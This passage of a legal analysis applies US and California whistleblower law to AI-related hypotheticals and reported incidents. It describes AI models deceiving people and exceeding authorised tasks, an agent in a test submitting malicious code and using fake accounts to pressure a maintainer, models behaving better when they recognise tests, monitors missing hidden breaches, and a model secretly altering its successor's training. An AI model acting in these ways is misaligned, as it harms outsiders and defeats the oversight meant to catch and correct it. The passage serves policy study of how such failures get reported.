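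An engineer at the company that made the eye clinic's tool could already use the contractor statutes. The AI WPA would add protection if the company had failed to respond appropriately to the errors. SB 53's danger clause would not help, because the harm happens one patient at a time.

### A chatbot and its younger users

Suppose an analyst on a chatbot company's safety team reads its logs and finds that in April the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 12 conversations with users who had said they were under 16. The company then updated the model, and in May there were 60 such conversations, although the number of young users had hardly changed. Parents reported that four of the children in those conversations later needed hospital treatment. The company added a link to a helpline, but there were still 58 such conversations in June. The analyst reports all this to a congressional committee.

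The harm has already occurred and is continuing, so its likelihood and timing should be easy to show. Injuries to children are clearly serious, and the analyst can identify the product, the update and the dates. The disclosure closely resembles Chambers's statement about the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, in which she reported a rise in accidents and gave its cause. The logs are better evidence than she had, because they record what the chatbot told each child.

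The company would probably dispute causation, since distressed children may turn to a chatbot because they are distressed, and some would have come to harm without it. The four hospital visits alone can't rule this out. But the analyst needs only a reasonable belief, and the fivefold rise after the update supports one well. In Chambers 2010, the Federal Circuit did not require Chambers to rule out other causes of the extra accidents.

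The result would change if the logs showed only that children spent more time with the chatbot and seemed unhappier. A judge might find that evidence too vague to assess, as the judge in Dalena Tripplet's Energy Department case found her description of her stress.

Under the AI WPA, the company could point to the helpline link as its response. June's figures would weaken that argument, because they show that the link made almost no difference. If the analyst had reported the problem on 1 June, before anyone could know whether the link worked, the bill's wording would have given the company a much better defence.

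SB 53's danger clause would not cover the report even if the chatbot injured hundreds of children, because each injury would be a separate incident. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, a 2026 Bloomberg Government article by two whistleblower lawyers, lists harm to children's mental health among the risks that the California law leaves out. An analyst in New York or Illinois could use the state's general whistleblower law instead, but one in California would have to find a law that the company had broken.

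Proving reprisal is a separate problem. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the WPA's burdens of proof, which the AI WPA would largely copy, a dismissal so soon after a protected disclosure could be enough to shift the burden to the employer.

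### Releasing a model that failed its tests

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by not deceiving people or exceeding its instructions. A company may still want to release a model that fails the company's own standard, because a delay costs money and rivals may get ahead.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

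A different company with similar results might decide to go ahead with its release. An engineer there might tell a senator's office, "Our new model failed its alignment tests, and we are releasing it on Monday." If the company fired the engineer, a judge would probably find that this sentence alone did not meet the danger standard. The near release date and the reference to a particular model help the engineer's case, but the engineer has not explained how anyone would get hurt. The guard in Smart lost for a similar reason, because he complained of poor training without describing any likely harm.

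The engineer can point out that OpenAI, a leading developer, treated such a failure as a reason not to release a model. An outsider could reasonably infer from this that the problem is serious, which helps the engineer show reasonable belief. The decision is weaker evidence of the likelihood of harm, since a company might withhold a model because it is unreliable, embarrassing or likely to lose customers.

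#### Facts that would strengthen the warning

Each fact in the table is hypothetical, and each answers a different objection.

| Added fact | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Hospitals will use the model to order patients' drugs | A way for the fault to injure people |
| In 500 simulated sessions, the model exceeded its authority and hid this in 20 | A measured likelihood |
| The monitoring system missed two of those 20 | A safeguard that does not fully work |
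| Hospitals will run 10,000 sessions a day from Monday | Timing and scale |
| The company's published framework forbids release after such a result | Support for reasonable belief, and a possible breach under SB 53 |

With these facts, the engineer's report looks much more like Julie Johnston's warning about weapons exercises. A judge could also follow its reasoning step by step. The model exceeds its authority in 4 percent of sessions, and the monitor misses a tenth of those, so 10,000 daily sessions would produce 40 unnoticed breaches a day. If one breach in 1,000 injures a patient, the hospitals can expect an injury every 25 days.

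The 4 percent is the weakest number because testers often design scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so a model may misbehave far more in tests than in ordinary use. If the true rate were a hundredth of the measured one, the same calculation would give one injury about every seven years. The company's lawyer would press this point, and it could decide the case. The engineer could answer with results from a trial in a real hospital, or with evidence that the simulated sessions were ordinary.

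Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with customers. An employee should report any sign of this. A test with the safeguards switched off mainly shows what a model can do, while a test with them on is better evidence of what it will do after release.

#### When a company fails its own standard

A company's published threshold is useful evidence because it shows what the company considered too risky before any dispute arose. In the parkway ruling, the Federal Circuit noted that Chambers's supervisor had acknowledged the link between police staffing and traffic safety. A company's framework could serve as a similar acknowledgement if it lists a test result as unacceptable.

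However, judges should not treat crossing the threshold as proof of danger. A cautious company may set a low threshold to give itself time to react, while a careless one may set it so high that a dangerous model passes. Treating every missed target as an admission would also give companies a reason to publish weaker targets. Crossing the threshold supports a reasonable belief that there is a danger, but the employee still has to explain how the failed test could lead to an injury.

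Passing a test has a similarly limited effect. If the hospital model had passed, an engineer who knew this would need a reason to distrust the result, such as that the test never let the model order drugs.

The AI WPA fits this disclosure better than most, because releasing a model without fixing a known danger is an obvious failure to respond appropriately. The engineer would still need some evidence of the danger, so the one-sentence warning to the senator's office would remain risky. In California, the engineer might not need to show danger at all if the company were a large developer that had broken its own framework, which would breach SB 53. If the company were publicly traded and had misled its shareholders about the tests, the engineer might also be able to use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Bloomberg Government lists among the existing protections.

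A report can also come too late. If an engineer at a company like OpenAI reported the failed tests after the company had shelved the model, the agency might well see no remaining danger, as with George Skrettas's report about a therapist who had already retired. If the company were still using the model internally, for instance to write software for hospitals, the engineer should report that use, because the remaining danger would come from it.

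### An agent that attacked outsiders

In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were switched off for the test. The institute said that no harm resulted.

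British employment law governs the institute's staff. But if something similar happened at a US federal testing office and an evaluator sent the transcript to a supervisor, the WPA would apply directly, and the danger would come from the government's own test.

The evaluator could easily show specificity, because the transcript identifies the project, the date and what the agent did. Two precedents help show that harm was likely. Johnston warned about realistic exercises that could injure participants or bystanders, a description that fits an AI test with a live internet connection. Dom Wadhwa, the VA doctor, relied on threats that had not yet led to an injury. When the institute replayed its scenario, telling the agent that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Results like these would suggest that the incident was not a chance event.

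The consequences are harder to judge, because the WPA protects warnings about public health or safety. Malicious code could kill people if it is in a program that hospitals use to run ventilators, but it would probably just waste people's time and money in one that sorts holiday photographs. The evaluator should therefore find out who uses the software. A report with no link to anyone's safety might still qualify as evidence of gross mismanagement if the office had carelessly connected the agent to the internet.

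The office's lawyer could also argue that the test worked as intended, since it exposed a fault under extreme conditions, nobody was harmed, and staff then disconnected the agent. If the office had fixed the arrangement, a judge might decide that the danger had passed. If the office planned another test the following week with the same settings, the evaluator's position would be much stronger. Neither side could count on winning, because the result depends so heavily on the software and on the next test.

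Under the AI WPA, a claim by an employee of the model's developer would focus on what the company did after the incident. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A company that investigates an incident openly can argue that it responded appropriately, although a published report does not show that it fixed the fault. The bill's reference to national security would help the employee if the agent had attacked software that the armed forces use.

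SB 53 would probably not cover such an incident. A single attack would reach the law's threshold for casualties or damage only if the software had enough users. The law has a separate duty to report deception, but it applies to a model that deceives its developer, and this agent deceived an outsider.

The incident would, however, strengthen a later employee's warning about a similar test environment, because the employee could cite an actual escape. Sayidali and colleagues note that the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems got out through a previously unknown vulnerability. Before that, an engineer who called the test environment weak could have offered only a prediction, and the company could have replied that nobody knew of a way out.

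### Badly protected weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying for its development and remove many of its safeguards. Suppose a security engineer learns that 300 employees can copy the weights of their company's best model, and that nobody reviews the records of who does. The engineer tells the company's head of security and then a federal agency.

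The danger standard fits this report poorly, even though the lapse is specific. Before anyone is hurt, a thief must steal the weights and someone must use the model in a way that injures people. The engineer has shown only that theft is possible. A judge could compare the report to the complaint in Mogyorossy, where a guard objected to having only three shells in his gun but gave no facts suggesting that he would need more.

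The closest precedent for the engineer is Miller, the luggage-screening case, in which the Board inferred that the threat was real from the government's efforts to prevent it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that spends heavily on guarding its model weights must believe that someone wants to steal them. This is a fair argument, but the theft of a model may only save a competitor money, without the direct loss of life that a bomb on an aircraft causes.

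Better evidence could bring the report much closer to Miller. For example, a security firm hired by the company to attempt a theft might have copied the weights in three out of five attempts without setting off an alarm. The company's own tests might show that the model, with its safeguards removed, can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. A current warning that a particular group was targeting the company would help show that the harm could happen soon, much as the hijacking alert strengthened Robert MacLean's disclosure about air marshals. But if anyone can already download an equally capable model, the theft would add little danger, and the engineer's claim would probably fail.

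Under the AI WPA, the engineer would not need most of this evidence. The engineer would have to show only a reasonable belief that the lapse could potentially let someone acquire the model, and that the model was at or above the state of the art. The company could reply that every computer system has weaknesses and that Congress cannot have meant to protect a report about each one. That may be a sensible objection to the bill's wording, but the wording is clear, and 300 unmonitored employees are more than a theoretical weakness.

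An engineer in California could also rely on what the company had promised. If a large developer's published framework limited access to 20 people, access by 300 would violate SB 53. SB 53 itself protects only "covered employees," but the state's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking. Without such a promise, the engineer would have to be a covered employee and show that the lapse created a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The evidence about pathogens would then matter far more than the number of people with access.

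### A warning of extinction

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported both this estimate and his judgment that current models are low-risk.

Suppose a researcher at a federal laboratory writes to its director, "Advanced AI has more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years", and cites Hubinger. No danger could be more substantial. But if the risk were the same each year, 10 percent over a decade would mean slightly more than 1 percent a year, about the same as the rare disaster discussed earlier, which a judge might find too unlikely.

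The larger problem is that the warning does not identify a model, a test or a decision by the laboratory, or how people would die. Its closest precedent is Standley's unsuccessful warning about nuclear explosions in space, which was more specific because it identified an instrument and an official who had decided to stop funding it. Chambers's "greatest fear", that someone might die at a monument, also did not meet the standard in Chambers 2011, even though she knew which monuments she meant.

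Hubinger's expertise makes his estimate more persuasive than a layperson's. But under Lachance a judge must look at the reasons for a belief, and one expert's number does not supply them. Nobody can check the estimate against a record of past extinctions. The agency could also easily reply that, on Hubinger's own view of current models, the danger would come mainly from systems that do not exist yet. The researcher would very probably lose. Bullock and Arnold expect a similar result under the AI WPA for fears about highly speculative harms.

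A lawyer for the researcher could still make a serious argument. A 10 percent probability is not negligible, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. Chambers 2008 excludes harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions", but a specialist who has spent years on the problem may have good reasons for thinking the conditions probable enough. A decade is also within the reasonably foreseeable future in many areas of government, such as pensions or dam maintenance. The lawyer could add that it would be strange for the law to protect a report about a danger to 11 patients' eyes but not a report about a danger to everyone's life.

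But the danger must also be specific, so the researcher has to connect the fear of extinction to something that another person can examine.

#### Turning the fear into a report

Suppose that the researcher works at a private AI company with federal contracts and can add the following facts:

- From March, the company will let its current model train the next one, and staff will check only 1 percent of its work.
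- In 50 trial runs, the model secretly changed the new model's training in three, and staff noticed one of the changes.
- Tests with the safeguards on show that the current model can break into the control systems of a typical electricity grid.
- The company's safety team recommended a delay until staff could detect such changes reliably, and managers refused.

These facts identify a system, a date, a measured fault and a weak safeguard. They also show how people could be hurt even without an extinction scenario, because hospitals and water supplies depend on electricity. The safety team's recommendation shows that informed people could share the researcher's belief, and it came with reasons a judge can examine. The closest precedents would now be Johnston and Miller instead of Standley.

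The company could correctly reply that three changes in 50 trials do not show that the next model will attack anything, and a judge who wanted evidence of likely injury might reject the claim. The outcome would depend largely on whether the changes were harmless or had made the new model less obedient. If they had made it less obedient, the researcher would have a reasonable chance of meeting the danger standard.

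The AI WPA would improve that chance. The managers' refusal to delay is evidence of a failure to respond appropriately, and an attack on the grid would threaten both national security and public safety. SB 53 might also apply. It covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and one long power cut could kill more than 50 people. The researcher would need to be a covered employee and to report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague.

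Even then, a judge might not protect a warning of "extinction". In Chambers 2011, the Board protected general statements that fairly summed up specific evidence, but not predictions that went beyond it. "We may lose control of a system that can shut down the grid" fairly sums up these facts, but "This will kill everyone" goes beyond them, because nothing in the trials shows how a power cut would kill the whole species. A researcher who believes the larger claim can still include it, since one unprotected sentence does not remove protection from the rest of the report. However, the company might try to discipline the researcher for that sentence alone.
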